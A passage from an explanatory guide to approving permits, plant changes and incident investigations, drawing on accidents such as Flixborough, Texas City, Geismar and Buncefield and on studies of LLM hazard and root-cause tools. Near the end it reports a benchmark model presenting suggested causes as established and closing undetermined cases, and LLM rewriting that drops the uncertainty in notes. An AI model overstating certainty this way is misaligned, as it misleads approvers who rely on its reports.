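An LLM can draft the hazards and precautions for the tank repair from the job description and earlier permits. It would probably suggest a gas test, spark-resistant tools and protection against falls, and it might remind a tired issuer of something they had forgotten. HSG250 already warns against a similar shortcut with older software, copying sections from other permits instead of assessing the job. Copying is harder to recognise in an AI draft because the wording is new each time. As a safeguard, the issuer could write down the hazards they saw on the roof before opening the draft.

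Finding conflicting jobs is a more promising use. A tool could have matched the two permits on Piper Alpha if it had access to a drawing that showed the relief valve on pump A's pipework. At Deer Park, it could have used the list of open permits, a site map and the wind direction to warn that many contractors were working downwind of an acid gas line. As with bypass logs, an LLM can help match inconsistent entries, but it can only find jobs that somebody has recorded. The tool should also show suspended permits, since these caused the trouble on Piper Alpha.

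GB 30871 allows no more than 30 minutes between taking a gas sample and starting hot work, and ordinary software can block a permit if the sample is older. The software cannot check whether the tester held the detector at the switch or at the bottom of the ladder. Competence records have a similar limit. The boilermakers at Deer Park had training and experience in partly running units, so a records check would have found no problem, but they didn't know that the unit they were in was partly running.

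Requiring workers to scan a code on the equipment could catch some mismatches between the permit and the equipment. If the boilermakers had needed to scan Blind 407's tag before starting, they would have had to find it, and a scan of Olin's tagged disc would have returned a number that did not match the permit. These checks don't need a trained model, but they depend on someone attaching the code to the right piece of equipment, since a worker can scan a tag on a railing without touching the flange.

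### HARNESS

*HARNESS* (2025), by Das, Wiggins and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes an AI tool for planning hazardous work at US Department of Energy sites. The tool is meant for the stage before a permit, when a planner decides how to do a job and what precautions it needs.

A planner or safety expert submits a work plan. An LLM, GPT-4o, summarises the plan and turns it into search queries, and the system searches 65,107 safety documents from 1990 to 2024 for similar events. It discards weak matches and ranks the rest. Other parts of the system list ways the job could fail, match hazards with controls, and compare the proposed precautions with the laboratory's policies. The system then reports past events and hazards or controls that the plan may have missed. The planners and experts decide what to change in the plan. The system is designed to learn from their corrections,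 but it does not issue permits.

The team tested six search methods on five work plans, with people grading up to 25 documents for each plan. Of the 25 documents in the best method's top-five lists, 23 (92%) were relevant. Searching with the plan's title alone found 22, a difference too small to show that the more elaborate method is better. The best method found about 24% of all the relevant documents, which is close to the maximum possible because each plan had roughly 19 relevant documents and each list held only five.

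Das and colleagues had another LLM, GPT-4, grade 20 of the reports from 1 to 5. The average was 5 for accuracy, 4 for clarity and usefulness, and 3 for completeness and specificity. The accuracy score is not enough to support the paper's conclusion that basing the reports on retrieved documents effectively prevents unsupported claims. GPT-4 compared each report with its work plan, and the paper gives no expert's grades to compare with the model's, so the perfect average may simply mean that GPT-4 graded leniently.

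The low scores are more informative, especially since the grader was generous elsewhere. Some reports missed risks specific to a facility. A live pipe five feet from an identical empty one is that kind of risk. Newer models would probably write better reports than GPT-4o, but they could not find that pipe in documents that do not mention it. The team did not measure forecast accuracy, agreement with experts or time saved, leaving these for future work, so there is no evidence yet that planners catch more hazards with HARNESS than without it.

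### Claims for electronic permits

Pisys, a software vendor, claims its electronic permit system is "fully compliant with HSG250". A product can support compliance, but much of HSG250 concerns what people do on site. Under the guidance, nobody should be able to issue an electronic permit remotely without a site visit, changes to a permit must reach everyone concerned, and crews need a printed copy at the job and a backup if the system fails. Software can require the issuer to confirm the visit, but the box for conflicting work at Deer Park shows that such a confirmation may provide little assurance.

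The *Standard for the Construction of Intelligent Warning System* (2024), from the Zhejiang Society of Emergency and Safety Science and Technology in China, specifies what software for monitoring special work across a chemical park should contain. A technology company proposed the standard and helped draft it, and the standard does not test whether such systems prevent accidents.

Independent sources are less favourable to electronic permits, but their evidence is indirect. HSE advises companies to assess the risks of changing from paper to electronic permits, and to train people in the permit process as well as the software. This advice does not measure how well electronic permits work. The accidents that CSB investigated are better evidence about causes. They involved problems that a digital form could easily reproduce, such as an ambiguous condition or a tag in the wrong place, but they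 do not show how often electronic systems prevent such errors.

A buyer could ask the vendor for results from sites it did not choose, including the number of wrong-equipment openings and missed conflicts before and after the change. The buyer could also enter the two Piper Alpha permits into a trial version, suspend the relief valve permit, and see whether the software lets a night operator return pump A to service.

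## Approving a change to the plant

A work permit covers one job on the solvent tank's roof, but the device the technician installs may stay there for twenty years. When the old level switch goes out of production and the site buys a different model, someone has to approve the new device as well as its installation.

Management of change has eight steps. Somebody recognises a change, and the person proposing it sets out the technical basis. Reviewers look for hazards and attach conditions. A manager approves the change, staff update the documents and train the operators, and a pre-startup safety review checks the result on the plant. Finally, someone closes the file, or removes the change on time if it was temporary.

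Two judgements determine most outcomes. The first is whether something counts as a change, because the other steps happen only if it does. The second is whether the reviewers together have the right expertise, because an approver can hardly weigh a hazard that no reviewer recognised.

### When a replacement is a change

A replacement in kind only has to satisfy the design specification, so OSHA's exemption for such replacements is a useful guide only if the specification is detailed. If a tank's specification is only "high-level switch, three-inch flange", almost any high-level switch with that flange qualifies. It is safer to ask whether the new part works on a different principle, needs something the old one didn't, such as power or settings, fails in a different way, or needs a different test. If the answer to any of these questions is "yes" or "don't know", the replacement counts as a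 change.

This test will send some harmless parts to review, which adds work. Mundy (2024) warns in *How Management of Change Failures Contributed to the Disaster* that an inefficient procedure can delay safety improvements or tempt people to bypass it. OSHA's guidance accepts a checklist review by one person for minor changes, which limits the added work.

Changes that involve no new part are easier to miss. Mundy, a process safety engineer at bp, writes that companies often treat change management as an engineering activity and neglect changes that start elsewhere. In his example from Flixborough, an English chemical works that exploded in 1974, staff had sprayed cooling water on a leaking reactor. An additive had made the water rich in nitrates, which cracked the steel shell. Mundy doubts that a review would have caught this unless it included both a chemist and someone who understood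 corrosion.

### From the technical basis to the expiry date

The technical basis explains what problem the change solves and why the solution should work, with calculations and marked-up drawings. Mundy describes a common mistake at this step, choosing a solution before studying the problem.

The hazard review should cover everything the change affects, including equipment that is not being modified. Reviewers need some independence from the proposer, and at least one of them should work on the plant. Anything they want done before start-up, such as a new support or a revised alarm setting, becomes a condition of approval with an owner and a deadline. The greater the risk that remains once the conditions are met, the more senior the approver should be.

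Before start-up, operators need updated procedures and training on the change. In the pre-startup safety review, a reviewer then compares the equipment with the approved drawing and checks each condition of approval. The reviewer must do this at the equipment, because the file describes what people intended to build, which may differ from what they installed.

Like a bypass, a temporary change needs an expiry date, and a new review if the site wants to keep it longer. At night, few engineers are on site to review an urgent change. Mundy describes companies that use a shortened emergency procedure, followed by a full assessment at the first opportunity. This is safe only if every shift has someone competent to refuse the change.

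### What to ask about the new level device

Suppose the old device on the solvent tank was a float switch, and the new one is an ultrasonic level transmitter. The transmitter sends a pulse of sound down to the liquid, times the echo, and opens an electrical contact when the surface comes close enough. It fits the same flange and uses the same wires to the trip.

| Matter | Answer that completes the form | What a competent reviewer asks |
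|---|---|---|
| Fit | Same flange | Is the trip point far enough below the sensor for it to measure there? |
| Foam | Not applicable | Does this tank ever foam, and does an echo still come back? |
| Vapour | Approved for flammable areas | How much does the solvent's vapour slow the sound? |
| Density | Same liquid | Did the float depend on density, and does the new device? |
| Failure direction | "Fail-safe" | What does the contact do if the power or the echo disappears? |
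| Test method | Existing procedure applies | How will the technician test the sensor as well as the valve? |
| Independence | Separate wiring | Does the tank's gauge use the same principle? |

The new device copes better than a float with changes in the liquid's density. A float sits lower in a lighter liquid, but an echo doesn't depend on density. The vapour does affect the reading, though perhaps less than a reviewer would expect. If the vapour slows sound by 10%, the instrument calculates a distance that is too long by a factor of 1/0.9. A trip set for 40 cm below the sensor then acts at 40 × 0.9 = 36 cm, so the liquid rises 4 cm further than intended.

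Foam could disable the trip altogether. It can absorb the ultrasonic pulse so that no echo returns, and many instruments let the user choose how they respond to a lost echo. If the instrument is set to hold the last reading, the contact stays closed while the tank fills. If the gauge is also ultrasonic, foam could disable the gauge, the alarm and the trip together.

The routine test might not reveal any of this. With the old switch, the technician could lift the float and watch the valve close. With the new one, the technician can enter a false high level from a menu, and the valve will close even if the sensor can't detect the liquid.

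An instrument engineer would know about the lost-echo setting but might not know that the tank foams after certain deliveries. An operator might know about the foam but not how it affects sound, so the two need to discuss the change as part of the review.

### Flixborough and the "routine plumbing job"

Nypro's Flixborough works heated cyclohexane, a liquid with many of the properties of petrol, to 155°C under pressure in a row of six reactors. On 27 March 1974 cyclohexane began leaking from Reactor 5, and the next morning a manager found a crack about six feet long, according to the Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), the report of the official inquiry. Those at a meeting that morning decided to remove the reactor and bridge the gap with a pipe, which they thought of as a "routine plumbing job".

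The openings were 28 inches across, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. The pipe needed bends because each reactor stood lower than the one before it. Staff calculated that a straight pipe of that size could carry the flow and hold the pressure, but they did no calculations for the bent one. Flexible joints called bellows connected each end of the pipe to a reactor. At working pressure, the contents pushed on the bellows with a force of about 38 tonnes, which tended to turn the pipe because its two ends were at different heights. The bellows manufacturer's guide clearly warned against such an arrangement without proper supports, but nobody consulted it. The only drawing of the pipe was in chalk on the workshop floor.

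Before restarting the plant, staff pressurised it to 9 kg/cm² to look for leaks. HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974* lists the lack of pressure testing on the installed pipework among the failings. That criticism is fair, because a leak test does not prove strength. The British Standard called for a test pressure of at least 1.3 times the design pressure, which would have exceeded the 11 kg/cm² at which the safety valves opened. The inquiry concluded that a test to that standard would almost certainly have broken the assembly and averted the disaster.

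The plant was running again by 1 April. The pipe held for two months, then failed during a start-up on 1 June. The cyclohexane vapour exploded and killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room.

The approval lacked a sound technical basis, largely because the people who took part did not have the right expertise. The works engineer, a chartered mechanical engineer, had left early in the year. His duties had passed to a man whose background was mainly electrical, and both the general works manager and the managing director were chemical engineers. An engineer at a related company was available by telephone. He told the Department of Employment's inquiry that, if asked, he would have insisted on finding the cause of the crack and inspecting the other reactors before a restart. One of Nypro's engineers sketched a proper support for the pipe, but nobody built it.

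The inquiry did not believe anyone had knowingly taken a risk. The managers wanted to restart quickly, which made the engineering problems easier to overlook. A modern change form would have required signatures, but the six men at the meeting could have signed it in good faith.

### Texas City and the trailers

Contractors at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, used trailers as offices during maintenance. Placing a trailer is easy to overlook as a change because it doesn't alter the process, but it can put people within reach of an explosion. BP's change procedure covered trailers, and the refinery began a review for the largest one, but contractors moved in before the review was complete.

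On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid escaped through a blowdown drum, a vessel with a stack open to the air, and the vapour exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180 (CSB, *Refinery Explosion and Fire*, 2007). All the dead were in or near trailers, which stood as close as 121 feet to the drum (CSB, *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*).

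A reviewer who asked about the drum's past releases would have had good reason to refuse to put trailers near it. CSB found eight serious incidents involving the drum between 1994 and 2004, six of which produced a flammable cloud at or near ground level. BP and the previous owner, Amoco, had investigated only three of the eight, so the reviewer might have learned more from the operators than from the files. Keeping trailers away was also practical. CSB later noted that a refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, had moved its contractor trailers off site in the early 2000s.

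The approval also failed because the refinery did not carry out the pre-startup safety review that BP's procedure required. Reiman (2023) explains in a university case study that the review should have ensured that the technical checks were complete and that all non-essential people were clear of the area. Even with the trailers in the wrong place, their occupants could have left before the start-up.

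The technical checks would have mattered too, because none of the tower's level instruments worked properly. The main one measured the level from the buoyancy of a submerged weight. Once liquid covered the weight completely, heating made the liquid less dense and the reading fell, so the operators saw a falling level while the tower filled. The tower had no automatic trip for high level.

BP had a program that could have shown sooner that start-ups were departing from the design. Repeated operation outside a limit was supposed to prompt an incident report or a change review. But nobody had switched on the program's reporting feature or set an upper limit for the liquid level in the tower, so earlier start-ups with too much liquid went unreported.

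### Geismar and the review that came after the valves

The Williams company's plant in Geismar, Louisiana, had two reboilers, heat exchangers that use hot water to boil propane for a distillation column. The original design had no valves between the reboilers and the column, so a relief valve on top of the column protected all three. In 2001, Williams added valves so that it could clean one reboiler while the other ran. The new valves could also cut a reboiler off from its only pressure relief.

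CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016) shows that Williams took the steps out of order. Workers installed the new valves during a shutdown that ended on 20 February. The pre-startup safety review took place on 1 February, but the change review did not begin until 2 March, and managers approved it on 6 April. By then the plant had been running with the valves for more than six weeks, so a reviewer who found a serious hazard would have had to ask for a shutdown.

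Six departments took part, including operations, maintenance and safety, so the review nominally covered a wide range of disciplines. Each department answered its own checklist with "yes", "no" or "n/a". The only overpressure protection listed was a car seal, a device that locks a valve in position, and the reviewers indicated that the new valves did not need one. They also decided that existing procedures were adequate and that the change needed no formal hazard analysis. The existing procedure was a general one for reboilers, with the water and the process fluid reversed. It seems nobody asked what would now protect a closed-off reboiler from bursting, although several departments probably employed someone who could have answered.

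The pre-startup review was a form with 21 questions. Reviewers left blank the ones about hazard analysis, operator training and whether relief paths were open, and management approved the form anyway.

Williams had several chances to correct the mistake. A hazard analysis in 2006 recommended locking open at least one valve on each reboiler. Staff locked open a valve on the operating reboiler only, without a change review, and recorded the recommendation as complete in 2010. In 2008, a consulting engineer had warned Williams by email that the reboilers lacked protection, but the company believed the 2006 recommendation dealt with it. The next hazard analysis, in 2011, listed locked-open valves on both reboilers as a safeguard because the team relied on the records and did not check the valves.

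By June 2013, the spare reboiler had been out of use for 16 months, and propane had collected in it unnoticed. On 13 June, a supervisor investigating a drop in water flow probably opened the reboiler's hot-water valves. The trapped propane expanded, and the reboiler burst about three minutes later. Two employees died and 167 people reported injuries.

CSB also criticises the choice of a locked valve over a relief valve. CCPS planning values put the probability of failing when needed at 0.01 for a relief valve and 0.1 for a car seal, ten times as high. The industry standard of the time presented the two options as nearly equivalent, so a reviewer who checked only for compliance could have accepted either. Williams has since put a relief valve on each reboiler.

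### How well language models find hazards

An LLM's output might have included the question that six departments missed, since overpressure is a standard concern for any closed vessel. Evidence on how reliably models do this is limited. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave the same piping diagram and a standard prompt to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini. Each model produced a complete HAZOP worksheet, which the team compared with one that experts had prepared.

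All four models scored above 86% on F1, a similarity measure that combines how much of the model's output matches the reference with how much of the reference it covers. But only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. A worksheet can apparently resemble an expert's closely and still be mostly wrong, so a vendor's similarity score deserves little weight. Gemini produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. If its validity was within the reported range, an engineer would have had to find and discard roughly 22 to 28 of them. The validity figures also don't show how many real hazards the models left out, which an approver would want to know.

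Lee and colleagues found that the safeguards the models suggested tended strongly to be procedural. Williams showed the same weakness when it relied on a locked valve, and a reviewer who accepted the models' suggestions could repeat it.

These figures describe older tools. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and models have improved too much since then for 19% to 37% to represent the performance of a product on sale today. The newer studies don't provide a replacement figure. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) reports about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes, but relies on experts' qualitative assessment because few industrial HAZOPs are available for comparison. In *AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025), experts reviewed a model's analysis of a portable water production system, which is much simpler than a refinery.

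A recent paper may still test older models. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o and a small version of Llama 3.1, on 60 scenarios in two formats, three times each. The prompts gave each sensor's reading and threshold. Assessing a reading against a known limit is much easier than noticing that a new valve has removed a vessel's protection.

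A site considering a tool could test it on the site's own past changes, especially those where a hazard was discovered later. Famous accidents make poor tests because accounts of them are probably in the model's training data.

Better models will not fix wrong records. In 2001, Geismar's piping diagram did not show the new valves. In 2006, the contractor leading the hazard analysis believed that both reboilers ran at once. Even a flawless model working from the 2011 records would have wrongly indicated that the spare reboiler had a lock.

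However, an LLM could have searched those records and shown contradictory entries side by side. In May 2012, for example, an employee wrote in an email that only the reboiler in service was to be locked open, but the tracking system recorded the work on both reboilers as complete. Blank answers and approvals dated after start-up are even easier to detect, and ordinary software can block a start-up until someone resolves them.

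### Dividing the work on a change

| Step | What a tool can prepare | What the approver must do |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the change | Compare orders and work requests with the specification | Decide whether it is a change |
| Technical basis | Collect data sheets and similar past changes | Confirm that a competent engineer did the design |
| Hazard review | Suggest deviations, after the team has made its own list | Choose the disciplines and hear disagreements |
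| Conditions | List them with owners and dates | Decide which must be complete before start-up |
| Approval | Find blanks, missing signatures and contradictions | Accept the remaining risk or refuse it |
| Documents and training | Find affected procedures and draft revisions | Confirm that operators understand what is different |
| Pre-startup safety review | Build a checklist from the conditions | Make sure that someone compares the plant with the drawing |
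| Expiry or close-out | Warn before the date | Have the change removed, or order a new review |

The approver can delegate many of the checks in the last column, but only to someone with the knowledge and time to do them. The team lists the hazards itself before reading an AI draft, because the draft can narrow what reviewers look for.

For the solvent tank, a tool could find the lost-echo setting in the manual and flag that the old test procedure mentions a float. The approver would still have to ask the operators on each shift whether the tank foams. If nobody knows, the new device should not count as a working trip until someone has watched it during several transfers, including one from the supplier whose solvent looks different.

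## Accepting a root cause and closing an investigation

Suppose the site fitted the ultrasonic level device without checking whether the tank foams, and the tank later nearly overfilled before an operator on patrol shut the inlet valve by hand. The manager who has to close the investigation was not there. No job is waiting for the manager's signature, and the only people who want it are those who want the file off their list.

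### Four claims in one signature

By signing, the manager accepts that the investigators have established what happened and in what order, that the causes they name explain it, and that the proposed actions would have prevented it. The manager also accepts that those actions are complete and effective. The report should contain enough information to judge all of this except whether the actions are effective, which may take months to establish.

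It is safer to close the analysis and the corrective actions separately, on different dates. If there is only one date, people are tempted to mark an action as complete when they have only ordered the part. Staff at Geismar recorded the reboiler recommendation as complete when the work was half done. OSHA's standard does not require a separate approval for either closure, so a site that wants both has to put them in its own procedure.

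*Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026), a paper on software for pharmaceutical quality management, describes how staff at drug factories handle a deviation. They contain the problem, analyse its cause and propose corrective actions. Designated people approve the actions, and staff then carry them out and check that they worked before anyone formally closes the case.

Until the actions for the solvent tank are closed, the manager should treat its trip as bypassed, with a compensating measure and a time limit.

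### Cause trees and repeated whys

A cause tree starts with the event and works backwards. The investigators write down, under "solvent near the rim", everything that had to be true at once: solvent was flowing in, the control system did not stop the pump, nobody in the control room stopped it, and the trip did not close the valve. They then ask what each of these required. Every branch needs evidence, such as a log entry, a test result or a witness account. If a branch has no evidence, the investigators keep it on the tree and mark it as unknown.

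The 5 Whys method is quicker. The team asks why the event happened, then why that happened, and so on about five times. For the tank, the team might answer that nobody stopped the transfer because the control-room operator did not notice the level, that she did not notice it because she was dealing with another alarm, and that this happened because the shift was one person short. These answers may all be true, but several protections had to fail that night, and the answers explain only one of those failures. A team that began by asking why the trip did not act would have ended up at the settings of the level device.

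The method also never requires anyone to produce evidence, and the answers tend to stop at the limit of what the team already knows. A shift manager and an instrument engineer could each ask five sensible questions and arrive at different causes. Asking the questions separately for each failed protection helps a good deal, though the team is then more or less drawing a tree of causes.

### Testing the explanation for the tank

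Suppose the draft report blames the operator for missing the high-level alarm.

A proposed root cause should also explain the other facts. If the operator had missed an alarm, it should appear in the control system's log, but the log has no high-level alarm for that night, so the operator did not miss one. The gauge reading stopped rising well below the alarm point and stayed flat while the pump ran. A stuck gauge would explain the flat reading and the missing alarm, but not the trip's behavior, because the trip has its own sensor and wiring.

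Foam would explain all of it if the gauge is ultrasonic too, and if both instruments hold their last reading when the echo disappears.

The foam explanation is wrong if both instruments recorded a strong echo throughout the transfer. Many instruments store echo strength, so the investigators may be able to check this. The explanation is also wrong if someone had set the trip to act on a lost echo. The investigators can also watch the next transfer of the same supplier's solvent, with a person at the pump's stop button.

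**Why did the protections not act?** The log shows that the level device never opened its contact, so the inlet valve never received a command to close. The technician should still test the valve, because it has failed a test before and may stick again. The operator on patrol showed that it could move by hand, but that doesn't prove that the trip could have moved it.

The maintenance system holds three similar work orders from the previous four months, which say much the same as "gauge frozen, restarted, reading correct". Each followed a transfer of that supplier's solvent. By the time a technician arrived, the foam had collapsed and the echo had returned. Restarting the gauge appeared to fix it, but the gauge would have recovered without a restart.

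| | Report that stops early | Report that explains the failed repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Gauge stuck; operator did not notice the level | Foam hid the surface from both instruments, which held their last readings |
| Evidence | Frozen display; interview with the operator | No alarm in the log; lost echo on both instruments, and again during a watched transfer |
| Why the trip did not act | Not covered | It had the same weakness as the gauge, and the routine test used a simulated level |
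| Earlier events | Not covered | Three restarts that seemed to work because the foam had gone |
| Why nobody found it sooner | Not covered | The change review did not ask operators about foam, and nobody compared the work orders |
| Actions | Restart the gauge; remind the operator to watch the level | Fit a trip that works on another principle; set an alarm for a lost echo; review any instrument after its second repair |
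| Proof that the actions work | The gauge reads correctly | The new trip acts during a supervised fill with foam present |

The early report contains no false statements. The gauge did freeze, and the operator did not notice the level. A manager who checked each sentence against the records would find nothing to correct, even though the next foaming delivery could overfill the tank.

### Buncefield and the gauge that stuck 14 times

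People at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, accepted for more than three months that a gauge had been repaired because it was working. The official account is the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, which HSE and the Environment Agency published in 2011, after the criminal trials.

Tank 912 had a gauge that fed the control-room display and three alarms, and an independent high-level switch that was meant to close the valves on the incoming pipelines. The tank was filling with petrol on the night of 10 December 2005. At 3:05 the next morning, the displayed level stopped rising. It stayed below all three alarm levels, so none of the alarms could sound, and the supervisors were used to relying on them. The switch did not close the valves either. Petrol began spilling from the roof vents by 5:37 a.m., and the vapour exploded just after 6:01, injuring more than 40 people.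 Nobody died, but the industrial estate next door was nearly empty at that hour on a Sunday.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank came back from maintenance on 31 August. Sometimes a supervisor freed it by "stowing" it, which meant raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. At other times the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, sent an engineer.

The switch had a different fault. In normal use, a padlock had to hold its test lever level. Without the padlock, the lever could drop and disable the switch. Motherwell's staff seem to have thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, and they did not fit it.

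| Job | What people accepted as success | What nobody settled |
|---|---|---|
| Stowing the gauge | The reading moved again | Why it had stuck |
| Engineers' visits | They adjusted stiff gears, and the gauge worked when they left | Why it stuck again after each visit, and who would change the bearings that they had reported |
| Periodic test of the switch | The raised lever set off the alarm circuit | Where the lever was after the test |
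| Replacing the switch in 2004 | The new switch did the same job | What it needed that the old one did not |

Nobody properly identified why the gauge stuck, but the COMAH Competent Authority still reached a useful conclusion by asking why the fault had been able to continue. It concluded that the most important root causes included the lack of an effective fault log and of maintenance that reliably responded to faults. The site had an electronic defects log, but the 14 failures were not on it, and the operations manager did not know how frequent they were. Supervisors tended not to log faults they could clear quickly. Motherwell also never asked why its engineers had to keep coming back.

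One supervisor did draw the right conclusion and asked for a back-up switch because the gauging system was becoming unreliable. Anyone reviewing the gauge's history could have gone further and asked what would stop the petrol the next time the gauge stuck. The answer was the switch, so somebody should have inspected it. An inspection may not have helped, though, since nobody at the site knew what the padlock was for.

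### How long a repair has to last

Fourteen failures in 102 days is one every 7.3 days. If a repair achieves nothing and the failures come at random, the chance that the gauge will nevertheless work for the next *t* days is

e^(−*t*/7.3)

At this failure rate, the chance that an unrepaired gauge shows no fault is 87% over one day, 38% over a week and 5% over 22 days. A gauge that works when the engineer leaves is therefore almost no evidence of a repair. As a rough rule, an approver should wait about three times the average gap between failures before accepting that a repair has worked, counting only time when the equipment was in use.

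The rule doesn't help with rare events. The solvent tank's level reached the trip point once every two years in the earlier arithmetic, so the manager would have to wait six years. The site instead has to create the dangerous condition under supervision and watch the protection operate, so the better report calls for a fill with foam in the tank.

### Three fires at Hoeganaes

Hoeganaes Corporation made iron powder for car parts at a plant in Gallatin, Tennessee. Three accidents there in 2011 killed five workers in less than four months, according to CSB's *Adoption of Case Study on the Hoeganaes Incidents* (2011).

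On 31 January a mechanic and an electrician were inspecting a bucket elevator, a machine that lifts powder through the plant. They asked the control room to restart the elevator's motor. The vibration shook fine iron dust into the air, the dust caught fire, and both men later died. On 29 March an engineer was replacing a furnace igniter and hammered at a gas connection that would not fit. Dust fell from the surfaces above him and ignited, but he survived. On 27 May mechanics were looking for a gas leak in a covered trench. Sparks from lifting the cover ignited hydrogen, and the explosion brought down burning dust from the rafters, and three workers died.

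Exposed wiring on the elevator motor probably ignited the first fire. Had the company settled on wiring as the root cause, it could have repaired the motor and left the fuel for the second fire in place. Bad wiring on one elevator gives no reason to expect a fire at a furnace, but CSB found dust up to four inches deep on almost every surface, which made a fire likely wherever a jolt and a spark coincided.

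CSB does not describe any formal closure of the January fire by Hoeganaes, and CSB's own investigation lasted until December. The clearer failure involved actions the company had committed to before 2011. In 2008 an insurer's audit recommended testing the dust. Tests in January 2009 showed that all three samples could explode, and Hoeganaes drew up a list of actions that included training its employees and studying the fire codes. Most of these were due before the first fire. The company could have completed them on time and still had the same dust on the rafters, because training does not remove dust. All five workers who died were wearing flame-resistant clothing, which the company relied on instead of controlling the dust, according to *Statement for News Conference* (Moure-Eraso and Banks, 2012).

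Evidence of earlier fires was available. Workers at Gallatin had experienced several small flash fires but rarely reported them, and the fires came to seem normal because nobody had been badly hurt. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Continues Investigation of Two Accidents* reports that flash fires during furnace repairs at the company's New Jersey plant killed one person in 1996 and injured two in 2000. In 1992, a hydrogen explosion at the same plant threw up iron dust and severely burned a worker, much like the accident at Gallatin in May 2011.

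Clearing the dust after January would probably have prevented the March fire. The hydrogen explosion came from a corroded pipe and would still have happened, but there would have been much less dust to burn afterwards. The mechanics in May also closed their own small investigation too early. They knew that the trench held hydrogen pipes, but they assumed the hissing gas was harmless nitrogen because a nitrogen pipe had recently leaked elsewhere in the plant, and nobody tested the air.

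According to CSB's *Status Change Summary*, the agency wanted the company's near-miss programme to include prompt investigations and defined responsibility for carrying out and resolving every recommendation. The government also had difficulty closing actions. In 2006 CSB had recommended that OSHA write a standard on combustible dust, and that recommendation was still open when the Hoeganaes case study appeared.

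### Finding similar events with a language model

Both plants had evidence scattered across records that nobody read together. As with bypass logs, an LLM could have matched entries such as "gauge flatlined" and "stowed 912", and counting them would then have shown the gauge's record. No tool could have counted the occasions that supervisors did not write down. Das and colleagues' search results are encouraging for retrieving similar events from elsewhere, though their test was small.

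Similar cases can also improve a model's guess at a cause. *Multi-Field Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Maritime Accident Root Cause Analysis* (2026) compares a model alone with one that first retrieves records of similar accidents at sea. In one case, a vessel with a drunken crew exploded. The model alone attributed the explosion to alcohol vapour, but with the earlier records it correctly named propane. In the other case, a stranding, the model alone inferred a vague structural defect from the "sudden impact" in the description, but with the records it identified a charting error. The paper selected these two cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often retrieval helps.

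Precedent can also mislead, as it did at Hoeganaes, where the mechanics reasoned from a recent similar event that was the wrong comparison. A retrieved case should go onto the cause tree as a branch that still needs evidence.

### Settling the cause

It is much harder to test whether a model can determine a cause, because there may be nothing to compare its answer with except another investigator's opinion. Real-time fault diagnosis is easier to grade where a repair soon proves the answer right or wrong. Official reports are the usual reference. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark that includes safety investigations, instead uses hypotheses written by an AI agent, so a high score means that a model agrees with an AI's reading of a human judgement. The agent is told to read an agency's whole report and write hypotheses that a careful investigator could have formed from the facts, "inspired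 by but not copied from the agency's analysis".

The most relevant test for an approver is *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (October 2026), because it also measures whether a model stops when it should. Its cases come from investigations of problems such as aircraft accidents, vehicle defects and server outages, and the reference answer is the official finding. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a recent Google model, named the reference cause in 84% of cases, but 91% of its answers presented something as established when the evidence only suggested it. Officials had left the cause undetermined in 41 of the cases, and the model closed 17 of these (41%) anyway. A much smaller model without special training overstated its certainty in 97% of answers.

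In one case, a small aircraft failed to climb on two attempts and hit trees on the third. A test after the accident found an apparent cause, one weak cylinder in the engine, but nobody had supervised the test and the maintenance records were unavailable. The official finding was a partial loss of engine power for undetermined reasons.

The 84% is impressive, and a manager could reasonably use such a model to suggest causes the team had missed. It is weaker support for letting the model close a case, because officials can be wrong, the model may have read some of the published reports during training, and none of the cases mentioned comes from a process plant. The 91% matters more for approval, because if a model sounds certain in nearly every answer, its certainty doesn't help the reader tell which answers are reliable.

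### Why a fluent account is easy to accept

*CloudIR-Bench* (2026), which tests models on failures in cloud computing, includes a case in which users could not upload files. The model correctly identified file upload as the part that failed, but attributed the failure to a generic problem with a "backend service, API, or database". The real cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers. The answer still received high scores because the scoring formulas counted words that it shared with the correct report. Cause statements often have the form "A due to B", where A is the visible effect, so a model can score well by getting A right even when B is wrong.

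A busy manager can make the same mistake as the scoring formula. The manager already knows that the tank nearly overfilled and that the gauge froze. If the report describes both accurately and in a clear order, it seems reliable by the time the manager reaches the cause, which is the one part the manager cannot check from memory.

Rough notes give some protection against this because their gaps are visible. A technician might write "gauge frozen, op busy w/ other alarm?" An LLM asked to turn that into a report could produce "The operator, occupied with another alarm, did not notice that the gauge had stopped responding." This version drops the question mark, which was the only sign that nobody had checked. People also smooth over gaps, but the effort it takes may remind them that they don't know. The effect on approvers is an inference, because *CloudIR-Bench* and *Not Until the Evidence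 Says So* grade what the models write, not whether a person who reads it closes a case too soon.

A site can make early closure less tempting by accepting "undetermined" as a valid finding. Suppose the instruments on the solvent tank had overwritten their echo records and the supplier had since changed the solvent, so nobody could reproduce the foam. The manager could close the analysis by recording foam as the most likely cause, but unproven. The new trip would still be worth requiring because it works on a different principle, so it would also protect the tank if the real cause had been a wrong setting or a faulty sensor.

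## Measuring what an approver's check is worth

The person who approves a bypass of the solvent tank's trip has some probability of missing a fault in the request, just as the trip has some probability of failing when it is needed. Suppose a site receives 1,000 bypass and permit requests a year, and 20 contain a fault that should stop the job. If the approvers miss one fault in ten, two dangerous requests go ahead each year. If they miss half, ten go ahead. The difference would probably not show in the accident record for years.

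The miss rate covers only one kind of error. An approver who refused every request would never miss a fault, but would stop the plant and teach people to avoid the procedure. A site therefore also needs to know how often its approvers refuse sound requests.

### Published figures for checkers

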